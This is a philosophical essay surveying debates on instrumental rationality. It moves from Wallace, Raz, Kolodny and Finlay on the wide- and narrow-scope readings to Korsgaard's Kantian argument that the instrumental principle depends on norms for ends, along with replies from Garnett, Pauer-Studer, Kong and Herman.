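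The obvious objection is that people can be wrong about what they intend. Suppose Ana tells herself all winter that training starts on Monday, and sincerely believes she intends to train when she does not. She no longer has the third belief, so her beliefs are consistent, but she still does not intend the means. Broome, among others, raised this objection to Wallace.

Wallace answers that we can normally tell what we intend, so a mistake about it is itself irrational. He adds that a sincere and lasting belief that you intend something will begin to shape your deliberation as an intention would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this, since we don't usually call a belief incoherent just because it is false, and a person may simply fail to notice that she hasn't formed an intention. Wallace's answer also seems too optimistic about procrastinators. Ana's belief that she intends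 to train may affect what she tells her friends but not whether she gets out of bed.

The encyclopedia also points out that the account can't easily explain what is wrong with intending to go to a game tonight while also intending not to go. A person with both intentions believes that going is possible and that not going is possible, and these beliefs are consistent. The conflict between her intentions therefore needs another explanation, which may also cover the conflict between Ana's end and her neglect of the means.

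### Raz: a malfunction, with no reason to repair it

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, agrees that something is wrong with people like Ana, but denies that there is a distinctive kind of rationality they lack. On his view, reasons to take means come from the value of what the means would achieve, and having something as an end adds no further reason. Annabel cares only about her career, and feeding her two-year-old is not one of her ends. She still has a reason to buy food, because she has a reason to feed the child.

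Raz also thinks that neglecting means and neglecting ends can be the same failing. Someone who believes he ought to care how well he teaches, but doesn't, is weak. Raz sees the same weakness in someone who does care but never writes detailed comments on his students' essays, although he believes good teaching requires them. We would call only the second person instrumentally irrational.

Suppose a woman has resolved to buy a car and knows that she must make an offer, but has no intention of ever making one. Raz says that she is malfunctioning. Her capacity to respond to the reasons she thinks she has is not working, which makes her a less effective agent. But it doesn't follow that she has any reason to make the offer or to give up on the car. Such a failure is sometimes lucky, as when a would-be murderer fails to buy the poison.

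Raz argues that the wide reading doesn't escape bootstrapping. Suppose you have a reason to do one of two things, either not intend *E* or do *M*. Doing *M* conforms to that reason, so you have a reason to do *M*. The poisoner therefore has a reason to use cyanide, though perhaps not a decisive one.

Broome rejects this step. Suppose you have a reason not to feel hungry this afternoon. Eating the lunch in front of you would prevent hunger, and so would killing yourself, but it doesn't follow that you have a reason to kill yourself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz is willing to accept that you do have such a reason, and that it sounds odd to mention it only because other reasons so heavily outweigh it. But then defenders of the wide reading can say the same about the poisoner's reason to use cyanide. They would be accepting the bootstrapping that Raz objected to,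 and he would no longer have grounds for his objection.

Wallace (2005), in *Comment on Raz*, makes a different objection. A person who sees that some means is necessary to her end feels immediate pressure to do something about it. Hardly anyone thinks of taking the means as a form of excellence in agency, and people who know their ends are bad are unlikely to be moved by the thought that they are pursuing them incompetently. The pressure must therefore come from something the agent can see for herself, and Wallace thinks it comes from her inconsistent beliefs.

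Raz had doubted that those beliefs could matter so much. Someone who attempts the impossible may waste a lot of effort, he argues, but someone who never takes the means at least avoids that effort. He also thinks that inconsistency alone gives us no reason to change our beliefs, since we all have some false ones and usually can't tell which they are. Wallace replies that Ana can trace the problem to a set of three beliefs, one of which is about her own intentions. She can make that one false whenever she likes by deciding to train. This is a good reply in Ana's case, but it works only if she notices the conflict.

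### Kolodny: her own judgement about her reasons

*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* observes that Raz's objections to instrumental rationality turned out to be special cases of broader worries Niko Kolodny has explored about whether coherence matters in itself. The encyclopedia's entry on the subject, which Kolodny co-wrote, sets out two parts of his position.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we may be able to find fault with attitudes that clash in this way without appealing to coherence. If Ana isn't going to train, her intention to run achieves nothing, and she has already given up a friend's wedding for it. She has ordinary reasons to think she would do better to intend to train or to stop intending to run.

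The other part explains why the requirement feels as if it had authority. When a friend tells Ana that she is being irrational, he is pointing to attitudes that she already thinks she has reason to change, or would think so if she considered the matter. The pressure she feels comes from her own judgement about her reasons. That judgement could be mistaken, so Kolodny calls the authority of rational requirements merely apparent. This seems a good answer to Wallace's point about felt pressure, because it explains the pressure without adding a norm of coherence.

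The best reply is a case in which a person becomes coherent by going against her reasons and her own judgement. An employee intends to kill her boss, knows that she ought to give up this intention, and has so far refused to take any means to it. She then forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for the killing. She still seems to have satisfied *some* requirement, and Kolodny's account can't explain this. Raz could say that one of her capacities is working again, although on his view this would not give her a reason to poison the coffee.

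### Finlay: a norm that nobody can break

Finlay denies that anyone is ever irrational in this way. He thinks the wide-scope principle captures what people mean by an instrumental norm, and that we can't violate it. He argues that intending an end is intending to act so as to bring it about, and that intending the necessary means is intending the same thing under another description.

This doesn't yet show that intending to run the marathon involves intending to train, because a person can intend an action under one description and not another. If you switch on the light to avoid treading on the kitten, you may know that you will also startle the fish without intending to. But Finlay thinks that beliefs about means provide the missing connection. An intention is a disposition to direct one's deliberation towards a target. If Ana believes that she can reach the marathon only through training,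 then as long as her deliberation is directed at the necessary means, it is directed at training, and if it isn't, she no longer intends to run.

Finlay's main example is a smoker who has resolved never to smoke again, starting now, and who then lights a cigarette. He says he can't imagine the smoker still intending, at that moment, never to smoke again. The smoker must have abandoned the end or replaced it with a more convenient one, such as stopping after this cigarette.

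He may be right about the smoker. Once the time to act has come, intending to abstain seems to require trying to abstain. But Ana's race is six months away, and Finlay's argument about her relies on a disposition. A fragile glass may not break when dropped if it lands on a cushion. Likewise, Ana's deliberation could be disposed to track whatever the marathon requires even if something stops it from leading her to train.

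We would need other evidence that Ana still intends to run. Raz suggests that feelings of conflict and guilt are part of the evidence that a person has an end. Finlay replies that people feel guilty about things they merely desire, or think they ought to have willed. That reply doesn't apply to evidence from Ana's actions, such as turning down the wedding.

### What this implies about ends

On the wide reading, coherence alone never requires an agent to keep an end. Ana can always comply by giving up the marathon, and she is equally coherent whether she does so for a good reason, a bad one or none. The narrow reading requires her to intend to train for as long as she intends to run the marathon, but it does not require her to keep intending to run it. Neither reading by itself settles whether she should stick to her plans over time, which is a separate question from whether her attitudes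 are coherent at a given moment.

She may have other reasons to persist, such as a promise to run with a friend or the value of the race itself. Raz also points out that money already spent on golf clubs can make it less sensible to switch to tennis, because tennis would mean buying more equipment. There is nothing inherently wrong with changing course, but someone who does so every other day is indecisive, which he counts as a defect in a rational agent. None of these considerations follows from the requirement that intentions and beliefs about means fit together.

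Coherence doesn't require anyone to give up an end either. The ruler can satisfy the requirement equally well by abandoning his plan to stay in power or by resolving to kill his rival.

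## Whether taking the means requires a reason for the end

In her 1997 paper, Korsgaard argues that the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone", because it can require nothing of us unless other norms direct us to adopt certain ends. Hardly anyone disputes the instrumental principle, but if she is right, anyone who agrees that Ana must either train or give up the marathon must also accept a more substantial claim, that there are norms about which ends to have.

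### From the means back to the end

Her argument turns on two ways of stating the principle. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a working paper that defends the opposite view, takes both from her text:

(a) If you have a reason to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means to it.

(b) If you are going to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means to it.

Korsgaard finds version (b) problematic because it derives a reason from a mere fact about what someone will do. If a man is going to pick a fight tonight, it doesn't seem to follow that he has a reason to look for a crowded pub. Version (a) avoids this problem by deriving one reason from another, but it applies to Ana only if she already has a reason to run the marathon.

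Ana may have an instrumental reason to run, such as getting fit. But we can then ask what reason she has to get fit, and eventually we reach something she pursues for its own sake. The instrumental principle can't supply a reason for that. If it is the only principle, her desire can't supply one either, because "you have a reason to pursue what you desire" is a separate principle about ends. So a Humean who says that Ana has a reason to train because she wants to run is relying on both principles while acknowledging only the instrumental one.

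In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard repeats that someone with no reason to will an end has no reason to take the means. She adds that for Kant an inclination is only a personal taste and does not by itself give anyone a reason to act on it. To act on an inclination, a person needs a principle that supports doing so, such as the principle of self-love, which favours satisfying inclinations when this will make her happy. So on this reading of Kant, every end a person wills rests on a principle of duty or prudence.

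### How much follows about ends

The weaker conclusion is that an agent bound by the instrumental principle must treat her end as worth pursuing. Ana might think the marathon worth running because it will be fun, because her father ran one, or only because she has decided to do it. The stronger conclusion is that there are ends every agent must have.

Korsgaard's wording covers both. In a sentence that *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* quotes, she says that hypothetical imperatives cannot exist without categorical ones, "or anyway" without principles directing us to certain ends, "or anyway" without something that gives our ends normative status. The last claim is much easier to accept than the first. In the abstract of the 2008 reprint, however, she makes the strong claim that there can be no requirement to take the means "unless there are also required ends".

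Every end may need something in its favour without there being an end that everyone must adopt, just as every loan needs a lender without there being one lender from whom everyone must borrow. Whatever makes the marathon worth running might have made it equally reasonable for Ana to take up the cello. She could also be wrong that the marathon is worth running and still be treating it as if it were.

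To reach the strong conclusion, Korsgaard needs the extra premise that an end can have this status only if there is some other end, or something else of value, that every agent must accept. Camillia Kong's *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* reconstructs Korsgaard's argument for this premise. For the instrumental principle to give you a reason, Korsgaard says, you must take your own act of will to be normative, so that "your willing the end in a sense makes it good". If we ask why our willing should have this power, we find that we really value our own rational agency, through which we give value to everything else we choose. Every agent would then have to value rational agency, whatever else she pursued.

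Both steps are open to doubt. A realist will say that Ana chooses the marathon because it is worth running, and that her choice adds nothing to its value. Even if choosing did confer value, it isn't obvious that someone who confers value must value her power to do so. For example, an umpire's ruling can make a batsman out even if the umpire doesn't think umpires are especially valuable.

Korsgaard also discusses a "heroic existentialist", who seems to accept the weak conclusion without the strong one. As Wallace describes him, he commits himself to an end without believing there was anything good about it beforehand, and regards his choice as creating the reason to pursue it. Korsgaard has some doubt whether such a person is possible. But if he is, he treats his end as worth pursuing, and nothing in the description requires him to have any particular end.

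### Getting as much as possible of what one wants

A Humean could accept that there must be a norm for ends and propose a very undemanding one, which is to satisfy as many of our desires as possible, giving more weight to the stronger ones. Economists often treat this as part of taking the means to our ends. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, argues that it is a further principle. The instrumental principle doesn't specify what our ends should be, so it can't require us to seek the greatest total satisfaction, or to prefer that total to a particular thing we want when the two conflict.

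Defenders of maximising reply that the total isn't an additional end, since it consists of the ends we already have. But suppose Ana wants to run the marathon, to sleep properly and to spend her evenings with friends. If the best total includes the running and the sleep but leaves out the evenings, then maximising requires her to give up something she wants. The instrumental principle doesn't justify this, because seeing her friends was one of her ends too. Korsgaard compares the mistake to one in John Stuart Mill's argument for utilitarianism. Mill inferred from each person's desire for his own happiness that everyone's happiness taken together is desirable, although the greatest total may require some people to give up their own.

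We could avoid the conflict by saying that people only *really* want what fits with their greatest overall satisfaction. This works for someone about to drink white vinegar that she believes is vodka, since she doesn't really want what is in the glass. It doesn't work for a heroin addict, who knows what he is taking. If we say that he doesn't really want it, we mean that it would be irrational for him to want it, which is already a judgement about ends. The principle would then also face Korsgaard's objection to the Humean account of instrumental reason, that nobody could knowingly violate it.

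Prudence also requires a kind of motivation that Humeans usually reject. Suppose you are tempted to skip the dentist because you fear the drill. If your desire to avoid a toothache later were enough to make you go, you would not be tempted. When you go anyway, you must be acting on the thought that going is better for you overall. A principle then moves you to do something your desires alone would not have made you do, which is what Kantians say happens in morality.

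Even efficiency goes beyond the bare instrumental principle. If Ana hires a private physiotherapist to follow her on every run, she may well be taking an effective means to running the marathon. We object because she also has to pay the rent. Korsgaard uses "balancing" for the demand that we weigh what we do for one project against its effects on our others.

The argument seems to succeed against anyone who thinks that maximising follows from the instrumental principle alone. It doesn't refute a person who simply holds that her greatest satisfaction is her good. Korsgaard calls that position "logically unassailable", though she adds that all dogmatic positions are. The argument also leaves room for a Humean who believes that desires give us reasons but has no view about total satisfaction. So even if the instrumental principle needs support from another principle, that principle might be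 one of prudence, or one that leaves each person to pursue what she happens to care about.

### Rum at midnight

Wallace rejects even the weak conclusion. A woman might decide at midnight to buy a bottle of rum, although she believes she shouldn't. The first shop she drives to is closed and the second has sold out, but she persists until she finds the one shop in town that will sell it to her. Philosophers call her action akratic because she acts intentionally against her own judgement of what is best. Wallace calls her skill "cleverness", a word he borrows from translations of Aristotle and uses for effectiveness in pursuing ends that the agent herself believes to be bad.

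She seems instrumentally rational. If she had decided to buy the rum, known that only one shop was open, and stayed on the sofa without changing her mind, she would have failed in the same way as Ana. Her mistake is having the wrong end, but the instrumental principle still appears to apply to that end.

Korsgaard needs to find some endorsement in the woman's choice. It might be the thought that there is something to be said for rum, but it can't be a judgement that buying the rum is best, because then she would not be acting against her judgement. Wallace agrees that people usually have some such belief when they act, but thinks they can act without it. Someone in a nasty mood might resolve to burn all his roommate's books while believing that nothing justifies it. On the first warm day of term, a teacher might skip his class for the beach without accepting that the pleasure of the beach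 gives him any reason to. Going to the beach would *look* good to him, much as a straight stick looks bent in water to someone who knows it is straight.

Korsgaard offers two reasons for thinking that choice must involve endorsement. First, she argues that a choice is mine, and not just something that happens in me, only if I could fail to carry it out, which requires a general principle that my conduct could fall short of. Wallace answers that a plan is enough. If the book-burner overlooks the cookbooks in the kitchen, he has failed by the standard of his own plan, whether or not he thinks the plan justified. Second, she says that to stay committed in the face of distraction I need "something to say to myself", and that it isn't enough to say I wanted this yesterday. Wallace replies that the book-burner can tell himself he has resolved to do it. That may not justify burning the books, but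 Wallace sees no reason why people can't carry out intentions they can't justify.

Wallace thinks Korsgaard goes wrong by considering only two possibilities. Either our desires fix our ends, or we choose them, and choosing an end means endorsing it. He thinks we can choose independently of our desires, which lets us act on our judgement when we are tempted not to. But the same ability also lets us act against our judgement. Belief is different. It is paradoxical to say "it is raining, but I don't believe it", but not to say "I really ought to stay in, but I'm going out for rum".

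If someone can commit to an end without endorsing it, the instrumental principle can apply to commitment alone. Wallace also reads the principle as governing combinations of attitudes, so it never implies that the woman has a reason to drive across town. He can therefore accept that she has no reason to look for a shop if she has no reason to buy rum, and still deny that the principle depends on reasons for ends. This looks like the weakest point in Korsgaard's argument, because the contrast between (a) and (b) concerns when we have a *reason* to take the means and doesn't show that a requirement of coherence depends on having a reason for the end.

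### What Korsgaard can say about the rum

The best reply draws on *The Myth of Egoism*, where Korsgaard argues that addiction damages the addict's power to govern himself. He takes the drug, then hides the failure from himself by thinking that it will do no harm just this once. She sees the same thing in people who won't admit to having dozed off, and in people who act on a hypnotist's suggestion and then make up a plausible reason. The woman who wants rum may also tell herself that she has had a hard week. Korsgaard could say that such excuses show how hard it is to act without presenting one's end as worth something, and that the purchase is not a clear case of choice.

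This is good psychology, but it doesn't quite answer the objection. If the excuse comes after the failure, it isn't what committed the woman to buying rum. And a person who keeps going after two disappointments does not look like someone who has lost the power to direct herself. Her self-control seems to have failed only over whether to buy rum.

A Korsgaardian might therefore question whether cleverness is enough for rationality. A fox that finds the one gap in a fence is clever, but nobody calls it irrational if it gives up and goes home. The woman differs because she holds herself to a plan. At the second shop she is tired and would like to go to bed, but she treats her decision as having authority over her tiredness. Perhaps that is all the endorsement Korsgaard needs. In a footnote that Wallace quotes, she says that the existentialist's ends are objects of his will and that he has endorsed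 them to that extent.

Wallace would say that the woman can treat the question as settled without regarding her decision as a reason. The two views are then not far apart. But if endorsement requires so little, any end that a person resolutely pursues will count as endorsed, including burning the books. The weak conclusion still holds, but it no longer gives Korsgaard much support for the strong one.

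Wallace concedes that endorsement matters elsewhere. If he believes he ought to spend next Saturday reading admissions files, he can hardly intend now to stay home and watch the game, since he would be hoping not to carry out that intention. Ana has to keep her intention for six months, and she probably couldn't do so while believing that the marathon was a bad idea. Wallace also thinks that endorsement matters for means that are useful but not necessary. For example, given everything else you want to do, it may be sensible to start a conference paper tomorrow even though you could start it next week. He suspects that this wider kind of coherence applies only to ends we think worth pursuing. Korsgaard may therefore be right about much ordinary planning even if she is wrong about the core principle.

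### Kant and the Mafioso

Interpreters of Kant disagree about whether hypothetical imperatives apply to impermissible ends. On Jamsheed Siyar's reading, they arise only for permissible ends. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard similarly makes the command to take the means conditional on both the end and the means being at least permissible.

Kong takes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which a Mafioso has adopted the end of killing someone. If he remains set on the murder, knows that he needs a gun, and never does anything about it, he seems just as incoherent as Ana. If hypothetical imperatives arise only for permissible ends, there is no imperative for him to get a gun. That result is attractive, because nobody wants to say that he ought to get one, but Siyar's reading would then have to explain his incoherence some other way or deny it. The wide-scope reading avoids this difficulty,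 as it does with the poisoner.

An end can also be permissible without the agent endorsing it. Buying rum at midnight is not immoral, so on this reading the woman in Wallace's example could be subject to a hypothetical imperative even though she thinks her end is bad. And a rule that excludes impermissible ends limits the instrumental principle, but it does not by itself establish which of the remaining ends to adopt, or that any end is required.

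Kong holds that instrumental and moral reason have separate sources, and she grounds instrumental norms in theoretical knowledge and practical efficiency. On her reading, to choose means well, a person must be open to how the world works, which is different from giving oneself a moral law. The Mafioso can therefore reason perfectly well about guns and still be wrong by the independent standard of moral reason.

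Kong thinks Korsgaard fails to maintain this separation. If all willing involves autonomy, and autonomy means willing one's maxims as universal laws, then the Mafioso automatically wills his plan to kill as a universal law, and must give it up because the plan can't be a universal law. Kong sees this as an attempt to derive moral criticism from instrumental reasoning itself. Korsgaard could reply that the Mafioso is subject to the moral standard and fails to meet it, since she allows that an attempt at willing can be defective. But she would still have to show that the moral standard is constitutive of willing, and the Mafioso's competence at taking the means to his ends doesn't show this.

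*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* also reads Kant as allowing instrumental norms to exist without moral ones. In its example, a person determined to lose twenty pounds concludes that she can do so only by giving up chocolate. She can't consistently remain determined and refuse the means. Because she still has a strong urge to eat chocolate, she experiences the necessity of giving it up as an "ought". The paper calls this a technical ought and distinguishes it from the oughts of prudence and morality, either of which can override it without making it false.

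The paper answers Korsgaard's argument from (a) by distinguishing objective reasons from subjective ones. A person has a subjective reason for an end if she holds it better to pursue the end than not to, even when she knows that by some other standard she ought not to. But if holding something to be better involves seeing it as worth pursuing, then the paper has accepted Korsgaard's weak conclusion. If it only means wanting one thing more than another, then the reason for taking the means again comes from a mere fact about the agent, which is what Korsgaard objected to in (b). The paper's point about consistency is a better reply, because it doesn't require a reason for the end.

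Korsgaard later described the relation between the two principles differently. According to a note in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, by 2009 she held that the instrumental principle is merely an aspect of a categorical requirement of rationality. On that view, it can't stand alone because it isn't a separate principle. But a critic who doubts that there is such a requirement will want an argument for it that doesn't assume the instrumental principle is part of it.

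## Whether agency limits which ends one may hold

If the instrumental principle is one aspect of a categorical requirement, as Korsgaard came to think, she needs an argument for that requirement which starts from action alone. The Kantian argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who acts must act on a principle, because otherwise nothing would distinguish her from her impulses.
2. If she does not borrow this principle from anything else, only its universal form can make it a law.
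3. Anyone who values an end must also value humanity, meaning the capacity to set ends.

An example shows how much each step would exclude. Leo wants his younger sister to give up her degree, keep house for him, and have no plans except the ones he makes for her. He intends to get her home by falsely promising to pay her fees next year.

### Choosing on a principle

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, begins with a difference between people and other animals. An animal attends to the world and its desires move it, but a person can notice that she has a desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. Once she has asked, the desire no longer settles what she will do, and she needs some principle for deciding.

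An agent might try to do without a principle by endorsing each desire for one occasion only. Korsgaard calls this particularistic willing and argues that it is impossible. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, reconstructs the argument. Suppose Ana wants both to run and to sleep, and chooses to run. If the choice is hers, she did more than watch one desire beat the other. She must identify with whatever favoured running, and Korsgaard thinks this has to be a principle, since a further desire would only compete with the first two. Someone who identified with each desire in turn would be "a mere heap" of impulses, with no agent to make the choice.

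The principle can allow exceptions. Ana may decide to run on every day scheduled in her training plan and then stay in bed with a fever, as long as she would treat a fever the same way on other mornings. Korsgaard calls such principles provisionally universal, because nobody can think of every case in advance.

The first step rules out only a way of willing, not any end. Someone who always does what he most feels like doing behaves like what Harry Frankfurt called a wanton, but he still has a principle, which is to treat his strongest desire as a reason. Leo has one too if he thinks his own comfort is worth pursuing whenever he can get it.

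Garnett objects that a person can step back from a principle just as easily as from a desire. If Ana asks why she should follow her training plan, her attachment to it may start to look like just another force in her, and she will need another principle to decide whether to follow it. In practice, people eventually stop reflecting and act on whatever they still identify with, which could be a desire. In an example Garnett takes from Frankfurt, a mother has concluded that she should give up her child for adoption, but when she has to sign the papers she can't do it. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons. It is hard to believe that she isn't acting, yet she wants to act on her desire to keep *this* child, and it doesn't follow that she wants other mothers to do the same or would do so herself with another child.

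Korsgaard replies in a footnote that such a person can specify which desire she identifies with only by saying that it is the one she is acting on, and that this is empty. But the mother can describe her desire in general terms while wanting only this instance of it, just as a small child knows that his blanket is a blanket but will not accept another one.

Garnett seems right about the mother. But an agent that willed *only* in this way, with no policies, would find it hard to carry out a six-month plan like Ana's. So people with long-term ends probably need some principles, though this is a weaker claim than Korsgaard's.

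### A law with nothing behind it

Ana still needs to know which principles to act on. Korsgaard finds Kant's answer in what she calls the Content Argument. Suppose God's command is the reason we ought to make only promises we intend to keep. Then the rule binds only those who are bound to obey God. A categorical imperative binds every rational being, so its authority can't depend on a further law in this way. It must tell us to act on principles that are laws in their own right. Kant thinks that without any outside source of authority, only a principle's universal form can make it a law.

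The same reasoning applies to a free will. The will is a kind of cause, and causes operate according to laws, so a free will must have a law. It can't take that law from anything outside itself, and for Kant even a person's own desires count as outside. But until it has a law, it has no reason to choose one law over another, so the only constraint on its law is that it be a law. The categorical imperative imposes the same constraint, since it requires us to act only on a maxim, or personal principle of action, that we could will as a law.

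A maxim includes both an act and the end it serves, and the test applies to the two together. Korsgaard illustrates this with three maxims based on a case in Plato: (1) to keep my own weapon because I want it, (2) to refuse to return your weapon because I want it, and (3) to refuse to return your weapon because you have gone mad and may hurt someone. Only the second is bad. It has the same end as the first and the same act as the third, so the fault must lie in how it combines act and end.

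Korsgaard adds that the categorical imperative is a test of principles and not a premise from which we derive them. A utilitarian can start from the principle that we should maximise happiness and add facts about what makes people happy. A Kantian starts with a proposed maxim and asks whether it could be a law. The test directly establishes only which maxims are permissible, and we discover duties when we find that the alternatives fail it. For example, if someone has to say something and may not lie, she must tell the truth.

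Leo's plan fails if the law has to hold for everyone. If everyone who wanted a free housekeeper made promises like his, nobody would believe them, and the promise would no longer get his sister home. But this rules out his means, not his end. He could look for an honest way to bring her home, and we would have to test that new maxim from the beginning.

Korsgaard herself points out a larger gap. A law is universal, but the argument doesn't settle what the law ranges over. If it tells the agent to act on whatever she desires at the moment, she will behave like a wanton. If it covers the interests of her whole life, she will be some kind of egoist. It is what Korsgaard calls the moral law only if it covers all rational beings. The moral law allows only maxims that every rational being could accept as part of a shared scheme of cooperation. Leo can adopt a lifelong policy of serving his own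 interests and meet every requirement the argument has established so far. Three decades later, in *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard still describes the link between autonomy and morality as something that remained for Kant to prove.

Extending the law to everyone is not enough. In an example that Garnett quotes from *Self-Constitution*, two people want the same object, and each thinks this gives him a reason to shoot the other. Each can accept that the other has an equally good reason. They will conclude that they are at war, and each will try to shoot first. Likewise, Leo can grant that his sister has as much reason to make him her servant as he has to make her his.

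Realists will also object to the claim that only form is left. They can say that "Do not cause pointless suffering" might be a fundamental law because of what suffering is like. Kant would reply that such a law comes from outside the will, so a will bound by it is not free. The Content Argument therefore depends on a demanding idea of freedom, which anyone who thinks we can freely respond to independent reasons will reject.

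### From being a runner to being human

The third step starts from what Korsgaard calls practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Ana is a nurse, a daughter and a runner, and each of these identities gives her reasons. Being a nurse, for example, gives her a reason not to gossip about her patients. But Ana could leave nursing or give up running, so we can ask why she should live up to any of them.

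Korsgaard answers that a reflective being needs some practical identity, because without one she would have no reasons and could not act. Ana has this need simply because she is human. If she treats running as a source of reasons, and sees that it can be one only because she needs some practical identity, she has to ask whether meeting this need matters. Korsgaard thinks Ana can only say yes, since otherwise all her other reasons would lose their support. Korsgaard concludes that "you must endorse your own humanity if you are to act at all".

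This is the first step that excludes ends. Ana could not make it her final end to become someone who never chooses anything for herself. If Leo has to value humanity in his sister as well as in himself, his end is excluded too, because he wants her to have no plans of her own. He can't value her capacity to set ends while aiming to prevent her from using it. This objection applies whatever means he chooses, unlike the objection to his false promise. He could still ask her to live with him and help in the house, as long as she was free to refuse, but that would be a different end.

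The objection raised in the last section still applies, because Ana might think her reasons come from her patients or the race and not from her own humanity. Another difficulty is that a strong practical identity can leave no room for the value of humanity. Cohen's Mafioso, for example, lives by a code of strength and honour. He doesn't act on every impulse, and he resists temptations to break the code. Pauer-Studer reports that Korsgaard accepts that his obligations to the code are real. She thinks he would give up the code if he reflected on the value of his humanity, but that whether he does so "depends on how much of the light of reflection is on".

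Pauer-Studer objects that the authority of morality can't depend on a gangster's capacity for reflection. Korsgaard could reply that the gangster is already committed to valuing humanity even if he hasn't noticed, just as people are committed to consequences of their beliefs that they have never worked out. That reply seems fair, but it works only if the argument from practical identity is valid. If the gangster follows the argument to the end and still cares only about his code, Korsgaard has to show where he went wrong.

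### Other people's reasons

The case against Leo's end also requires a step from the value of his own humanity to the value of his sister's. Korsgaard admits that consistency doesn't justify this step. Leo can consistently accept that his sister's humanity gives *her* reasons, just as his gives him reasons, without taking her reasons into account.

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard argues that reasons were never private in this way. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that could not, even in principle, be communicated to others. If I were the only person who could ever identify the sensation I call "S", then whatever seemed to me to be S would be S, and I could never misuse the word. But a word that can't be misused has no meaning. Korsgaard argues that reasons also require a rule and the possibility of failing to follow it. On her view,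 one part of a person makes the rule and another follows it. If a person can bind herself in this way, other people must be able to bind her too.

Ordinary life provides some support for this. If a friend calls Ana's name as she runs past, she can keep going, but she will probably feel that she should shout back an excuse. If Leo's sister asks how he would like to be treated the way he treats her, he will realise that he would resent it and would think his objection gave the other person a reason to stop. If he sees himself as one person among others, he must then accept that her objection gives him a reason to stop.

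An egoist will say that this only shows how easily people give in to one another. The point about resentment answers him better than the point about calling someone's name, because resentment involves a claim about what other people ought to do. But it works only on someone who makes such claims. Leo might hate being treated as a servant and fight against it without thinking that the other person had any reason to stop. Pauer-Studer objects that a reason can be public, in the sense that I can communicate it, without others having to accept it. For example, a chess player can understand why her opponent wants to take her queen and still have no reason to let him.

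In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard argues from the unity of a person over time. She uses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He wants to give the land to the peasants but expects to become more conservative with age, so he signs a contract to do it that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself because he treats his future reasons as obstacles and not as reasons. She argues that to be a single agent over time, he must give weight to reasons he will have later, and that if reasons can have force across times, they can also have force across people.

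Garnett replies with a different nobleman, who believes that every nobleman has a reason to give his land to his own serfs. This reason is private, since it doesn't give anyone else a reason to help those serfs. But it applies to him at every age, so he can judge that his older self would be making a mistake, even if he doesn't accept public reasons. Garnett adds that a supremely virtuous person who expected to become corrupt might also have to plot against her future self. So agency over time doesn't seem to require the kind of reason that would rule out Leo's end.

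### Herman's two required ends

Barbara Herman, in *Obligatory Ends*, defends Kant's claim that everyone must have two ends: their own rational perfection and the happiness of others. She thinks that desiring something does not by itself give a person a reason to pursue it. Something has to show that it is worth pursuing, so the will needs a standard for ends as well as for actions.

Herman bases the standard on the fact that human beings don't automatically will correctly. We overlook exceptions, misjudge our circumstances, and assume that we are special. Anyone with a rational will therefore has the end of willing correctly, and must take the means to it. These include gathering information, learning to imagine and deliberate, and avoiding ways of living that damage these abilities. Herman says that this "looks like a trick" but isn't one. Her argument is unusual in using the instrumental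 principle to get from a formal standard to an end with some content.

This end doesn't have to be the purpose of everything we do. Someone who has lunch with a friend wants to enjoy herself, and it would be odd if she had come to improve her reasoning. On Herman's view, the required end explains why enjoyment is worth pursuing at all, since people whose lives contain no pleasure find it harder to think clearly. It also explains what is wrong with pleasures that take over a life and leave a person dull and insensitive. Ana's marathon would pass this test, unless it left her too exhausted to think about anything else. Nobody should take a job that requires callousness or hours of boring repetition if they can avoid it, and Herman adds that nobody should offer such a job to anyone else.

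Herman's argument for the second end also starts from the conditions of one's own willing. We learn from other people how to reason, and we can make sense of the human world only if we assume they act for reasons too. A young child also has to learn that her parents can care about other things without abandoning her, and that their happiness can give her pleasure. Herman thinks a child who never learns this may become unable to love, and that this would impair her as an agent. We therefore have to promote the part of other people's happiness that affects their ability to reason and live well. Leo's end fails here too, because he wants to prevent his sister from developing and using these abilities.

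The first part of this argument seems stronger than the second. Whatever correct willing is, someone who has it as an end needs to be able to think. But that may not rule out much, since a swindler also benefits from clear thinking and self-control. Whether he wills incorrectly depends on the standard of correctness, which takes us back to the argument about universal law. Leo also needs some other people to be rational, but not necessarily his sister. Herman acknowledges that we might sometimes benefit from another person's inability to reason, and replies that we may not think it good *in general* to do so. Leo could agree and still want an exception. To refuse him one, Herman has to rely on the requirement of universality, not on Leo's dependence on others.

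### Whether wrongdoers act

If the moral law is constitutive of action, someone who breaks it does not seem to act, and so does not seem to act wrongly. Korsgaard's general answer is that something can be more or less of an action, which requires that people can follow the categorical imperative to different degrees. But her argument about particularistic willing seems to leave only two possibilities, acting on a principle or being a heap of impulses.

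Korsgaard uses Plato's comparison between a person and a city to explain how agency can come in degrees. A Canadian pundit who demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology speaks only for himself, but when the foreign minister demands it, Canada has made a demand, because its constitution gives her the authority to speak for it. In the same way, a person acts as a whole when her reason approves a desire, and only part of her acts when a desire bypasses reason. Some constitutions also hold a person together better than others. People can live by honour, prudence, whim or a single obsession, but Korsgaard thinks each of these will sometimes fail them, and that only a just person stays unified whatever happens.

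Garnett doubts that this kind of unity has much to do with morality. Korsgaard's example of a person who lives by whim is Jeremy, a student who sits down to revise for an exam and then goes out for some air. He goes into a shop to look at a book, meets a friend who takes him to a bar, gets a headache from the noise, and goes home without having had a beer, looked at the book or done any work. Garnett points out that a just person could have the same evening. If the book was a rare edition that Jeremy's father would love, and Jeremy hoped to win the friend's affections, he might have had a good reason for each change of plan. And the tyrant, whom Korsgaard considers less unified than Jeremy, lets nothing distract him from his obsession.

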